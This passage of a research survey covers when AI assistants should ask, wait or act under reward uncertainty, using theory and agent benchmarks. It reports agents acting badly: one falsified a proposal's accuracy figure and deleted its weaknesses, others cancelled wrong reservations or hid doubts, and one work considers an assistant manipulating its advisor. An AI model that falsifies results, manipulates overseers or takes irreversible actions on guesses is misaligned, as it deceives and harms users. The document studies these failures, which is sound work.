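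The imitator keeps the true model among those it considers at every step with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is the probability it initially gave that model. As long as it does, its choices come to match the demonstrator's. Events that would be extremely unlikely if the demonstrator were acting also stay unlikely with the imitator, provided the environment responds to an action in the same way whoever chose it. This last guarantee is weak because the upper limit on an event's probability under the imitator falls very slowly as the event becomes less likely under the demonstrator.

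A smaller α makes the imitator less likely to drop the true model, but also makes it consider more models and ask more often. The bound on the sum of the cubed probabilities grows with 1/α³.

Cohen and colleagues tested the imitator in a simulated travel agency with three clients. For each request, the demonstrator decided whether a restaurant should have each of four features, such as vegetarian options or a Michelin star. The imitator started with about half a million models of how the demonstrator decides, and α was 10^−14. A client would quit once the recommendations were at least 100 times more likely under some other set of tastes than under the client's own.

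Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator asked about 487 questions per run, and no client quit. Requests arrived in about three eighths of the steps, so it asked a question on roughly 4 percent of requests. At step 1,000 of one run, the probability of a particular recommendation ranged from 0.11 to 0.44 across the models it considered plausible, and the imitator used the lowest value, 0.11.

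The test is stronger evidence for the method than the formal limit on questions. If all the models were equally likely at the start, the chance of ever dropping the true one was at most about five in a billion. But with such a small α, the limit on questions would be far larger than the number of steps in the test. The test's design also guaranteed that the true model was among the candidates.

### What fails without the assumptions

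The robot with the carpets needs a complete list of the features that matter to its user. If a cat is asleep on one of the routes and the robot has no feature for the cat, it can't ask about the cat and may treat the route as safe. The imitator doesn't need such a list, but at least one of its models of the demonstrator must be accurate. If she would unpack the boxes but every model it takes seriously predicts that she would throw them away, it throws them away without asking. It learns only from her choices, so it may never find out it was wrong.

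False answers also cause different problems for the two methods. The robot treats each answer as certain and never asks about the same feature twice. If 5 percent of answers are wrong in the two-route example and the user says that features 1 and 2 are free, there is still an 8 percent chance that at least one is locked. The imitator's models are probabilistic, so it can handle a demonstrator who chooses differently from day to day, but it will copy mistakes she makes regularly.

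Mistaken probabilities do less harm to the robot than to the imitator. The robot may ask its questions in a bad order, but it still changes only features that the user has called free. Zhang and colleagues' method ignores any relation between features, such as when an answer about one carpet reveals something about another, but the robot is still safe in this sense when such relations exist. Cohen and colleagues' guarantee that the imitator keeps the true model does not apply if α is larger than the probability the imitator first gave that model. They give no general advice on estimating that probability.

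*Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* deals with an advisor who may become unreliable, for example because the assistant has manipulated them. An assistant that can hand its choices to the advisor achieves nearly the best possible value over a long enough horizon, if the truth is among its hypotheses. The result also requires that the assistant can avoid corrupting the advisor for a long time at little loss, and that the advisor is strongly averse to being corrupted, an assumption the author calls unrealistically strong.

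The same essay explains why some outside knowledge is necessary. Suppose an action is a trap in some possible worlds but necessary for a good result in others, and the assistant cannot observe which kind of world it is in before acting. Then no method can guarantee a good result without help from someone who knows more.

Other researchers let people respond with more than "free" or "locked". *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) treats side effects as a result of an incomplete reward and uses human feedback to learn a penalty for them. This feedback can include demonstrations, corrections and rankings.

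### How many questions are unavoidable

Research on selective sampling examines how many answers a learner needs when it can choose which cases to ask about. In *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression*, Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues (2023) study a learner whose expert gives noisy answers. The learner asks the expert when the gap between its two best options is small compared with its uncertainty about them.

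Leaving out logarithmic factors, the number of questions over T rounds is at most

T_ε + (regression error × eluder dimension) / ε²

Here T_ε is the number of rounds in which the expert's preference between the two best options is weaker than ε. The regression error measures how much worse the learner predicts the expert's answers than the best model on its list does. The eluder dimension is roughly the length of the longest series of cases in which the learner could still mispredict each case after seeing all the earlier ones. We can choose any ε. A larger value shrinks the second term but includes more rounds in T_ε.

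Sekhari and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a learner with low regret cannot avoid this kind of dependence, even if the expert never has to choose between nearly equal options. For example, suppose an assistant serves 100 returning clients, and the usual recommendation suits all of them except possibly one. An answer about one ordinary client reveals almost nothing about the other 99. If the assistant never asks about the exception, it repeats the same mistake every time that client visits.

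The method also extends to tasks with many steps that start again after each attempt. When the expert is noisy, the number of demonstrations needed by a learner that only studies recordings may grow exponentially with the length of the task. Asking the expert during the task avoids this. In a simulation of balancing a pole on a cart, the method performed as well as methods that ask at every step, while asking far fewer questions.

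Questions are harder to avoid when a single mistake can be permanent. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, prove that, in general, an assistant that doesn't keep asking its mentor at a steady rate is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor could avoid one with certainty.

The result is better if the mentor's policy belongs to a simple enough class that the assistant knows, and if an action the mentor took in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one, so that the assistant can generalize. Then the share of steps on which the assistant asks a question and its extra risk of catastrophe compared with the mentor both go to zero as the planned number of steps grows.

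*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends this from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward. The assistant predicts what the mentor would do and looks for the most similar past situation in which the mentor took that action. If that situation is too different from the current one, the assistant asks the mentor. It also sometimes asks at random to improve its predictions. It needs no probabilities over possible worlds and never observes its reward.

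Plaut and colleagues prove that, over T steps, the number of questions and the reward lost compared with the mentor both grow more slowly than T. If it takes n numbers to describe a situation, both grow roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Ignoring constants, a million steps would require about 32,000 questions when n is 1 and about 530,000 when n is 10. The algorithm therefore avoids relatively few questions when situations take many numbers to describe, and Plaut and colleagues say it isn't ready for practical use. The algorithm also needs a perfect measure of how similar two situations are, and reliably recognizing unfamiliar situations remains an open problem.

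## Simulations comparing acting, waiting and asking

A simulation can measure whether asking leaves the user better off than guessing, because the researchers choose the true reward and can run several assistants on the same task. Limits on the number of questions don't measure that benefit. In *Planning Delayed-Response Queries and Transient Policies under Reward Uncertainty* (2012), Cohn, Durfee and Singh compared assistants that guess, wait and ask while they build a machine.

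The machine has three components, and each comes in three types. The assistant spends one step selecting a component and another assigning it a type, so the job takes at least six steps. It can't change a type later. Every step until the machine is finished lowers the reward by 0.2, and the discount factor is 0.9. The assistant considers ten candidate rewards equally likely. At the start it can ask which type the user would choose for one component, and a truthful answer arrives two steps later.

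Cohn and colleagues ran 180 trials with different candidate rewards. The assistant that did best planned its question together with what to do until the answer arrived. An assistant that asked a question but kept to its original plan until the answer arrived came second, and one that never asked came third. An assistant that asked the best question and then waited for the answer did worst.

### Why waiting did worst

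A rough calculation gives the same order. The reward for each type was a random number between 0 and 3. On average, the type that looks best before any answer is worth about 1.73 and the type that is actually best is worth 2.25, so an answer about one component adds about 0.5. The calculation assumes that the reward arrives when the machine is finished, and it leaves out anything the answer reveals about the other components.

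| Plan | Reward from the components | Steps to finish | Value at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 5.2 | 6 | 2.1 |
| Ask, wait, then build | 5.7 | 8 | 1.6 |
| Ask about one component and build another meanwhile | 5.7 | 6 | 2.4 |

The last column includes discounting and the penalty for each step. Waiting two steps reduces the value of everything afterward by 19 percent, which outweighs the gain from the answer. Even an answer that revealed the best type for all three components would only make waiting about as good as never asking.

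The rules of the test also favored acting. The assistant can ask only one question, so it has to guess the types of two components anyway and may as well make one of those guesses while it waits. If it could ask a second question when the first answer arrived, it would have to guess only the first component's type, and the value would rise to about 2.7.

### How the joint planner works

The joint planner scores each pair of a question and an interim plan by adding three parts:

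value = −(penalty for asking) + (expected reward while waiting) + (expected value once the answer arrives)

To find the third part, the planner lists the possible answers to a question and the belief each would produce. For each belief, and each state the assistant might be in when the answer arrives, it calculates the best value from there on, using ordinary planning for the average reward. It then finds the best interim plan by treating the waiting period as a short task with those values as its final rewards. It repeats this for every question and picks the best pair of question and interim plan. If the delay is uncertain, it averages over the possible arrival times.

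An answer is useful only if it arrives before the assistant makes the choice it concerns. The second-best assistant fixed the order in which it built the components without considering any question. It sometimes had to skip the most useful question because it would have assigned the relevant component before the answer arrived. The joint planner asked about components it was unsure of and assigned ones it was surer of while it waited for answers.

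The planner is slow because it has to evaluate many possible beliefs, 382 for each state in this test. Grouping similar beliefs into 20 clusters gave nearly the same reward with about 30 percent of the computation. But only ten of the 382 beliefs were distinct, so the test doesn't show how well grouping works when more of them differ.

### When no interim action is safe

Cohn and colleagues note that an assistant might justifiably wait if it is very unsure about every component and the possible rewards are high enough. For example, if a machine has a single component, the assistant can select it in the first step without committing to a type. It then has to guess a type or wait one more step for the answer. By the same rough calculation, guessing is worth 1.18 and waiting 1.28. If the rewards were ten times as large and the penalty per step stayed the same, guessing would be worth 15.2 and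 waiting 17.7.

The boxes in the hall resemble this smaller machine. The assistant can walk to the hall while it waits for a reply, but once there it has no more useful work that suits both rewards. So although waiting did poorly in the larger machine, that isn't a reason to guess in the hall.

### Asking only about rewards that affect the plan

The machine-building assistant could ask only one question, but Regan and Boutilier studied an assistant that keeps asking until its remaining uncertainty no longer affects its plan. It starts with a lower and an upper limit on the reward for each action in each state, and follows the minimax regret policy for those limits.

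In the hall, with the garage worth 6, their method of adding the worst reward in each round could run like this:

| Round | Rewards on the list | Best policy for the list | Its largest regret on the list | Its largest regret under any candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reward 1 | Throw the boxes away | 0 | 10, under reward 2 |
| 2 | Rewards 1 and 2 | Move them to the garage | 4 | 4 |

The minimax regret always lies between the values in the last two columns, so the algorithm can stop before they are equal if a rough answer is enough. In tests on random problems, the gap shrank very quickly in the early rounds.

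Each round also produces a rival policy, the one that is optimal under the worst reward. The assistant uses it to choose the next question. If neither its own policy nor the rival ever takes some action, learning the reward for that action won't change the regret between them. The assistant therefore gives each action in each state the score

(upper limit − lower limit) × (the larger of the two policies' visit counts)

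It picks the action with the highest score and asks whether that action's reward is at least the midpoint of its range. Either answer halves the range. An action with a range of 10 scores 0 if neither policy takes it, while an action with a range of 1 scores 3 if the rival policy takes it three times.

Regan and Boutilier tested this on 20 random problems with ten states and five actions, so each problem had 50 unknown rewards. Maximum regret fell to zero in fewer than 100 questions on average. The assistant had a nearly optimal policy after fewer than 50 questions and used the rest to prove that the policy was good. It never asked about most of the rewards, but asked up to eight questions about a few important ones.

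At the end, the ranges still had 67.8 percent of their original total length. The simpler rule of always asking about the widest range cut the total to 15.6 percent, but it reduced regret more slowly because the answers were less useful for choosing an action.

In a second test, the assistant divided three units of computing resources between two servers as demand changed. This problem had 900 unknown rewards, one for each of ten actions in 90 states. Regret was almost zero after 200 questions, which covered an average of only 106.5 rewards, or 12 percent.

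The same tests included an assistant that used maximin. Its policies took much less time to compute, but in the server task it asked about 68 percent of the rewards, and its regret was higher. It weighted each range only by its own policy's visits, so it had no direct way to ask about a rival policy that might be better. After the first few rounds on the random problems, the minimax regret assistant also achieved a higher guaranteed value, which maximin is meant to maximize, because it asked more useful questions.

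The questions reduced minimax regret to zero, so one policy was optimal under every remaining candidate reward, even though the true reward was still unknown. Together with the machine test, this suggests that an assistant should resolve a disagreement between candidate rewards only if the answer could change a choice it hasn't yet made. The pie robot needs to know which filling to use before it fills the crust, but not how much more Alice likes apple than cherry.

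### If the options change

An assistant that learns only what its current plan requires may have to start again when new options appear. Suppose it learns that the user wants the boxes gone, so it prepares to throw them away. If a clearance firm then offers to buy them unopened, the assistant needs to know whether the user would put up with strangers in the house for the money, a question it had no reason to ask before.

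Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization*, address this problem in the allocation of donor hearts, where the available policies change with the supply of donors and clinical practice. They ask people to compare hypothetical results of the whole system, such as different combinations of survival after transplant and deaths on the waiting list, whether or not any current policy could produce them. They use the answers to estimate how much weight each person gives each goal, and these weights still apply when the available policies change.

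This took about 40 questions per participant on average. Judged by the participants' combined weights, the researchers' optimized policy achieved 95 percent of the best value possible in hindsight, compared with 66 percent for current US policy. The method is practical because it assumes that a person's overall preference is a weighted sum of a few goals. Zilberstein and colleagues prove that without an assumption of this kind, the information needed can grow exponentially with the number of goals.

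### Simulations with language models

Recent simulations use language models that carry out longer tasks. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how much an agent loses by starting work before it has all the information it needs. They gave agents 84 tasks with incomplete instructions and supplied the missing information after 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of the usual number of actions. The agents, which ran on models from late 2025, couldn't ask for it sooner.

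The next table covers tasks that didn't make clear what the agent should produce, which are the closest match to conflicting candidate rewards. It gives the percentage of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| When the agent learned the goal | Short tool-use tasks | Office tasks | Code repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80 | 20 | 83 |
| After 10 percent of the work | 78 | 11 | 86 |
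| After 30 percent | 50 | 8 | 81 |
| After 50 percent | 44 | 10 | 67 |
| After 70 percent | 39 | 8 | 81 |
| After 90 percent | 39 | 12 | 71 |
| Never | 40 | 12 | 46 |

In the short tool-use tasks, the agent lost almost nothing by taking one or two actions before learning the goal. By 30 percent of the way through, about three quarters of the benefit of learning it was gone. Gulati and colleagues attribute this to how many of the agent's actions depend on the missing information. If most do, the agent has already committed itself by the time a late answer arrives.

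The pattern is much weaker elsewhere. In code repair, even an answer near the end was far better than none, possibly because an agent can rewrite code more easily than it can undo other work. The office tasks were so hard that timing made no clear difference. According to the abstract, information about the goal loses nearly all its value after 10 percent of the work. But this doesn't fit the code repair results, and the tool-use result comes from only 18 task-model pairs.

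A late answer was sometimes worse than none. On the tool-use tasks, agents that were never told which data to use succeeded in 33 percent of cases, while agents that were told near the end succeeded in 25 percent. In the other two kinds of task, learning which data to use late did no harm.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues provide more evidence that reducing uncertainty is the wrong goal. They compared REVOIR, which asks a clarifying question only if the answer should improve the result enough, with methods that ask to become more certain of what the user means. On ambiguous questions that the assistant had to answer without later correction, those methods gave answers of similar quality to REVOIR's but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many clarifying questions when running on the same small model.

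On the household cooking tasks, REVOIR satisfied about 50 percent of the user's preferences without examples from other users. An assistant that always asked did about as well, but it asked about eleven times as many questions. With examples, REVOIR was about six percentage points ahead of that assistant, so this advantage may come from the examples rather than from better questions.

### Several agents waiting for one person

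Always asking works badly when the person is busy. Wang and colleagues simulated 864 sets of three or four tasks, in which each agent lacked one piece of information and all the agents put their questions to the same person. They added up each rule's penalties for delays, searches and questions, and compared the total with that of the best possible plan.

Agents that always asked had a total penalty 31 percent above the minimum on average, compared with 43 percent for agents that searched once before asking. The excess from always asking was 6 percent when the person was always available and 60 percent when the person was available a quarter of the time.

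Their own method came within 0.07 percent of the minimum on average. It first finds the best plan for each task alone and for each pair of tasks that share the person. The difference between the paired and separate plans is how much the two tasks delay each other. The method adds up these delays over all pairs to estimate the future penalty of each possible next step, then takes the step with the lowest total.

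The best order for a person to answer agents' questions can depend on tasks that those questions don't concern. In one example, task A is urgent, and its agent has a 75 percent chance of finding the missing information in old records. Task B is less urgent, and its agent has a 10 percent chance. If these are the only tasks, the person should answer A's question first. If a third task needs an answer that only the person can give, the person should answer B's question first, because A's agent will probably find its own answer and leave the person free for the third task.

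These agents never act on a guess, so the test compares ways of getting an answer but does not show when to act without one. REVOIR can guess, but its simulated users reply at once. The agents in the timing experiment could not choose when they learned the goal. So none of these 2026 simulations repeats the full comparison from the machine test, in which an assistant could guess, wait for a slow reply, or do other work in the meantime.

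### What simulated users leave untested

The assistants in the two older studies received only truthful answers. This assumption matters most for Regan and Boutilier, because each answer permanently removes half of a range. If a user answers 5 percent of questions wrongly, the chance of answering 100 questions without a mistake is 0.6 percent. After a mistake, the true reward lies outside the range, and the assistant can calculate zero regret for the wrong policy. Later answers about the same reward won't reveal the mistake, since they only narrow the range toward the edge nearest the true reward. The harm is small if people make mistakes mainly when the true reward is close to the midpoint.

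Zilberstein and colleagues allow for such errors by assuming that people may misjudge two results of nearly equal value. In their simulations with noisy answers, their method had 30 percent less error than a recent competing method that needs about as many questions.

A program that simulates the user may also accept things a person wouldn't. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues checked their program against human annotators, who agreed with it on 72 of 89 decisions about whether to accept an answer.

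Simulations also often give the assistant the user's response time. In the machine test, the delay was always two steps. When Wang and colleagues gave their method an estimate of the person's availability that was 0.2 too low, its average loss was only 0.74 percent, but the loss rose to 10 percent in one set of tasks.

The older problems were also tiny. Exact search for the worst reward was practical only for small problems, but an approximation was much faster and usually came close. Oh and Kim later sped up a related method by orders of magnitude. Its running time grows in proportion to the number of policies that are optimal under some candidate, which can be far larger than the number of states and actions.

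A person could not easily answer the questions in their original form, which ask whether the reward for one action in one situation is at least some number. Regan and Boutilier suggest asking people to choose between a certain outcome and a gamble instead, but their simulated users never made such a choice.

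## Studies with human users and language model assistants

Fern and colleagues tested their assistant with 12 graduate students. The assistant infers a user's goal from what the user does. The students moved around a grid of 49 squares to collect something such as wood or food, and had to open a door to leave each square. After each action by a student, the assistant could open one of the doors or do nothing.

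Opening the wrong door was no worse for the student than doing nothing, so the assistant always guessed. It reduced the number of actions by 51 to 55 percent, depending on how it estimated the value of each door. Opening doors at random would have reduced it by 25 percent, and an assistant that knew the goal would have reduced it by 78 percent. Even that assistant couldn't eliminate every action, because the student always opened the first door. This also means the test leaves out the hardest case, in which the assistant has to act first with no evidence.

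### Why guessing works when mistakes are harmless

Fern and colleagues proved that a short-sighted assistant has low regret in tasks like this one, where the user accepts any help that suits their goal and ignores the rest. At each step, the assistant offers the action that suits the most goals still possible, weighted by their initial probabilities. If the user rejects the offer, the assistant can rule out at least half of the remaining probability. If the offered action suited at least half of it, the rejection rules out all the goals that action suited. If the offered action suited less than half, the action the user chose instead suits no more than that, and only the goals that action suits remain possible.

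With eight equally likely goals, the assistant makes at most three wrong guesses, however long the task is. In general, the expected number of wrong guesses is at most the entropy of the goal distribution, which never exceeds the base-2 logarithm of the number of goals. In some tasks, no assistant can average fewer wrong guesses than half that logarithm. A rejected offer gives the assistant much the same information as an answer to a question, so it has little need to ask questions.

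In a second test, students cooked one of eight dishes and couldn't ignore what the assistant did. One version of the assistant usually waited until one recipe was much more likely than the others, and saved the students 54 percent of their actions. Another version acted sooner and saved them 64 percent. Waiting did worse here, but the researchers hadn't let the assistant pour ingredients into the bowl, an irreversible action that would have given it a reason to wait.

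An assistant can also hedge by showing several options at once. In a third test, with a simulated user, the assistant suggested three of 226 folders each time the user opened or saved a file. The user needed 1.23 clicks on average, compared with 2.6 for the Windows default. The assistant could not ask a question in any of the three tests.

### Building a house without asking

In the Minecraft game that Laidlaw and colleagues used, a correct block earns 1 and a wrong one loses 1, because someone has to remove it. If we ignore what the assistant might learn, placing a block is better than doing nothing only when the block is more likely right than wrong. Even if the logarithmic limit on wrong guesses applied, it would be too high to help. For 10^400 equally likely houses the limit is about 1,329 wrong guesses, while a simulated user building alone needs only about 245 actions.

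AssistanceZero plans with a neural network that takes as input all the actions of the user and the assistant so far. The network outputs candidate actions for the assistant, an estimate of future reward, a prediction of the user's next action, and a probability for each type of block at each location. A search then simulates sequences of actions. After each step, it samples the user's next action from the network's predictions and updates the predicted house. The reward for a step is an average over the houses that are still possible. A plan can therefore include waiting for the user to reveal more about the house.

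At the start, the assistant knows only what houses tend to look like. In one example, it watches the user outline the foundation and then digs the foundation out. PPO, a standard training method, produced an assistant that stayed close to the default action throughout, because most of its early blocks were wrong and it learned to build almost nothing. It completed none of the house on average, or 7 percent after the researchers adjusted its training. AssistanceZero completed 27 percent and cut the simulated user's actions from 200 to 158. These figures cover whole houses, so they don't show how much of the benefit came from the opening moves.

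The researchers also trained a network to predict a builder's next action without seeing the goal. The network acted only when it was confident, and it built about 2 percent of the house when paired with a simulated user. After further training on recordings of an expert human assistant, it built about 3 percent. AssistanceZero built 26 percent with the same simulated user.

Sixteen people then each built the same house five times, first for practice and then under four conditions in varying order: alone, with the assistant trained on the expert's recordings, with AssistanceZero, and with an expert human player. They didn't know which assistant they had. They rated the helpfulness of the assistant trained on recordings 1.7 out of 5, AssistanceZero 3.1, and the human expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone.

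Participants particularly liked how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. In one case it built the walls too high, and when the user broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant broke the others. As in the 2026 block-building game, the user's actions took the place of answers. The study is good evidence for guessing and accepting correction when mistakes are easy to undo. It can't show how the assistant would handle the boxes in the hall, because the players could break any wrong block and the assistant had no way to ask.

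### From plausible actions to questions

KnowNo, a method that Ren and colleagues published in 2023, lets a robot ask about ambiguous instructions given in ordinary language. A language model lists possible next actions and scores each one. The designers use example tasks to set a cutoff, so that the actions scoring above it include the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90 percent. The robot acts if only one action passes and asks for clarification if several do. For example, if there is a metal bowl and a plastic bowl on the counter, "put the bowl in the microwave" leaves two possible actions, so the robot asks which bowl to use.

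KnowNo's guarantee holds only if new tasks resemble the calibration examples. Its rule also counts plausible actions without weighing the harm of a mistake, so a robot using it might ask which of two identical bowls to use. The ask-or-act threshold would rule out that question because the answer would not improve the result.

Current language model assistants face the same choice when they manage email, files and bookings. *AgentAbstain* includes the instruction "clean up my Gmail", which could mean archiving, deleting or unsubscribing. The benchmark counts asking or presenting the options as correct, and silently picking one as a failure.

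*Just Do It!?* (2025) gives two examples of such silent choices by agents that operate a computer. One agent shared a user's notes with full access, although the instruction suggested that the user hardly knew the recipient. Another, asked to make sure a proposal was accepted, deleted the section on weaknesses and changed an accuracy figure from 37 to 95 percent, when it could have improved the grammar instead. These examples show that agents can make such choices, but not how often they do.

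### Two reservations under one name

*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents guess when the action is irreversible. In one of its 16 kinds of task, a user asks an agent to cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva, but two reservations are under that name. The agent can search, open a record, or cancel. The researchers varied what the search returned and counted how often agents went ahead. They tested 36 earlier agents and three of the newest models: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

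| What the search returns | Earlier agents that act (%) | Newest models that act (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The only matching record | 80 | 96–100 |
| One of two records, with no sign of the other | 79 | 93–100 |
| One of two records, and a note that others may match | 79 | 3–14 |
| One of two records, and a count of two | 54 | 0 |
| Both records | 20 | 0 |

If the user is equally likely to mean either reservation, an agent that picks one is wrong half the time. The earlier agents would have cancelled the wrong flight in about 27 percent of the runs in which they knew the count, and in about 10 percent of those in which they saw both records. By the ask-or-act threshold, guessing makes sense here only if a question is worse for the user than half the harm of a wrong cancellation. One short question is probably not that bad, so these guesses conflict with the theory.

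The newest models followed the theory's recommendations much more closely. Opening the second record is harmless whichever reservation the user means, so it is a common action, like making the pie crust. When the search gave a count of two, the newest models always opened the second record and then never cancelled. Most earlier agents opened it in fewer than half of their runs. They rarely cancelled after opening it, but cancelled about three quarters of the time when they didn't open it.

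That last comparison doesn't prove that looking made the agents careful, since each agent chose whether to look. The effect of the search results is clearer because the researchers controlled them. More reasoning also seems to help. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b opened the second record in under 10 percent of runs at low reasoning effort and in over 90 percent at high effort, where it acted on two records in under 5 percent of runs.

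If nothing an agent sees depends on whether a second record exists, it cannot ask only when there is one. Zhao and colleagues prove that such an agent is equally likely to act before its first question with or without a second record. Warning it that other records may match doesn't solve this. The warning made the newest models hold back as often when there was one record as when there were two, so they stopped even when they had no need to ask.

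A user's remarks can make agents more or less likely to guess. When users asked agents to delete a folder and added that it was empty, agents that saw a count of one item went ahead in 28 percent of runs, compared with 67 percent without the remark. But when users said that there was only one reservation and the search found two, the remark raised the rate of acting from 65 to 78 percent. These averages cover only agents that nearly always acted when the request was clear. The difference may be because earlier agents check a claim about the record they are about to change, but trust the user about records they can't see.

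The researchers also told 13 earlier agents that the action could be undone. Agents that had held back now acted more often, which is reasonable if the user learns of the doubt in time to object. But 11 of the 12 agents that acted after seeing a count mentioned the doubt in at most half of those runs, so the user would often have had no reason to undo the action.

### What an answer has to settle

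The same study tested a customer service task in which two customers shared a name and a zip code. When the search returned only the wrong customer, 13 earlier agents changed that customer's account in about a quarter of conversations, and two of the newest models did so in about a fifth. The researchers then made the search tool require a street address. When the simulated user knew the address, the agents never changed the wrong account, and they completed 66.5 percent of tasks, compared with 66 percent when only one customer had the name.

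An answer helped only if it distinguished the two accounts. The two newest models made 14 changes to a wrong account after raising a doubt about it. Ten of these changes followed an answer that couldn't identify the right customer, and none followed an answer that did. The value-of-information calculations predict this, because an answer that fits both candidates leaves the assistant's belief unchanged.

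Permission questions have a similar problem, because a yes doesn't answer a question like "Shall I throw the boxes away or unpack them?" *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gave agents the fixed reply "Yes, go ahead with that action" whenever they ended a task with a question. Agents carried out the action 97.5 percent of the time after a simple request for permission, 65 percent after a question that offered an alternative, and 33 percent after a question about timing.

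### Agents that ask less when they act

Pochampally also compared reversible actions with irreversible ones. One scenario asks an agent to clean up generated files in a downloads folder. In one version the proposed action moves a file to the trash, where the user can restore it for 30 days, and in the other it deletes the file permanently. Across 12 such pairs, ten models approved the irreversible action less often than the reversible one, by 17 to 63 percentage points depending on the model. The direction of the effect fits the theory, but its size is uncertain because 13 of the 24 pairs that varied either reversibility or the stakes also changed something else.

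These figures come from models judging an action shown to them. When the same models carried out 48 of the tasks with simulated tools, all of them asked less often. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask in 47.5 percent of its judgments but in only 4.2 percent of the tasks it carried out. Every task offered a question as one of the available actions, so the models could have asked instead of guessing. The two settings differ in several other ways, including whether the model sees a proposed action, and the test doesn't show which difference explains the lower rates.

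The judgments of three computer science students served as the standard for identifying mistakes. The models acted in 20 to 59 percent of the cases where most of the students thought an agent should stop, and held back in 19 to 29 percent of the cases where most would have let it act. The students often disagreed, so we shouldn't treat every departure from the majority view as an error.

The models did far better when a written policy specified which actions needed approval, and three of them made the right choice in at least 97 percent of those cases. So the guessing appears when a model has to work out for itself what the user would allow, and doesn't come from a general inability to follow rules. Most scenarios concern permission for one clear action, and only a few leave out a fact the agent needs, so the benchmark tests conflicts between candidate rewards only indirectly.

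### Coding agents

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) finds that agents working on software infrastructure didn't ask more questions when an instruction put more of a system at risk. According to the theory, an assistant should ask more often when a mistake would do more harm. The paper's explanation is that knowing an instruction is dangerous doesn't tell the agent which fact is missing, so it has nothing specific to ask about. Very vague instructions caused a similar problem, and agents guessed or put off the work.

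The software around a model also affects how often it asks the user questions. The same small model asked roughly three times as often in OpenAI's Codex as in OpenCode, another coding tool. The researchers suspect this is because Codex gives the model an explicit tool for asking the user. If so, a low rate of asking may reflect the product as much as the model's judgment.

*CONTRA* (2026) brings coding agents closer to the theory by testing a question before asking it. The agent writes programs for the different answers a user might give, runs them, and asks only if they behave differently. With a limit of five questions, agents that used this method balanced asking necessary questions against avoiding needless ones better than agents that relied on the model to decide. Models deciding without this test often missed necessary questions.

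Training can also make agents ask more questions. The agent in *CLEAT* (2026) asked before answering 85.6 percent of incomplete instructions, and it decided correctly whether to ask 84 percent of the time across complete and incomplete instructions. But more questions don't always help. In *Asking What Matters* (2026), agents questioned a simulated user before they started programming, and irrelevant or unusable answers offset whatever they gained from extra questions.

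Writing code is often a harmless first step because the agent can rewrite it, but deleting a database or changing a live server is riskier. A coding agent's average rate of asking the user may therefore not show how often it asks in the cases that most resemble the example of the boxes in the hall.

### How often deployed agents stop to ask

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines usage data from the company's coding agent, Claude Code. The agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. It also asked more often than users interrupted it. Cosmic, a software company that wrote about the findings, reports that on the most complex tasks the agent asked for clarification in 16.4 percent of turns and users interrupted it in 7.1 percent. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

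Many of these stops concerned what the user wanted. The agent stopped to offer a choice between approaches in 35 percent of cases, to clarify a vague request in 13 percent, and to get approval in 11 percent. Other stops had little to do with uncertain rewards, such as the 12 percent in which the agent needed a password or other access.

Users also let the agent guess and then corrected it. People with about ten sessions interrupted 5 percent of turns, while more experienced users interrupted about 9 percent. Newer users used full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and those with 750 sessions used it in more than 40 percent. The theory supports this approach when mistakes are easy to notice and fix, as they often are in programming.

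In a separate sample of about a million actions by agents running on Anthropic's models, 0.8 percent, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible. Anthropic can't tell how many of these were part of tests, and its figures don't include how often agents asked before acting.

The data can't show whether the agents asked at the right times. There is no record of what users wanted when the agents didn't ask, so nobody can calculate how often they guessed wrong. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moment, and that a planning feature in the product may affect how often it asks. Claude itself classified the sessions. The figures come from one company and end in early 2026, before the newest models in the flight reservation test were released.

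Most programming sessions may also begin with less conflict than the boxes do. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions and estimates that people made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do, but 20 percent of those about how to do it. A user who has already chosen the goal leaves the agent with fewer candidate rewards. But each user message led to about ten actions on average, so an agent that misunderstands the goal can do a lot of work on the wrong task before the user writes again.
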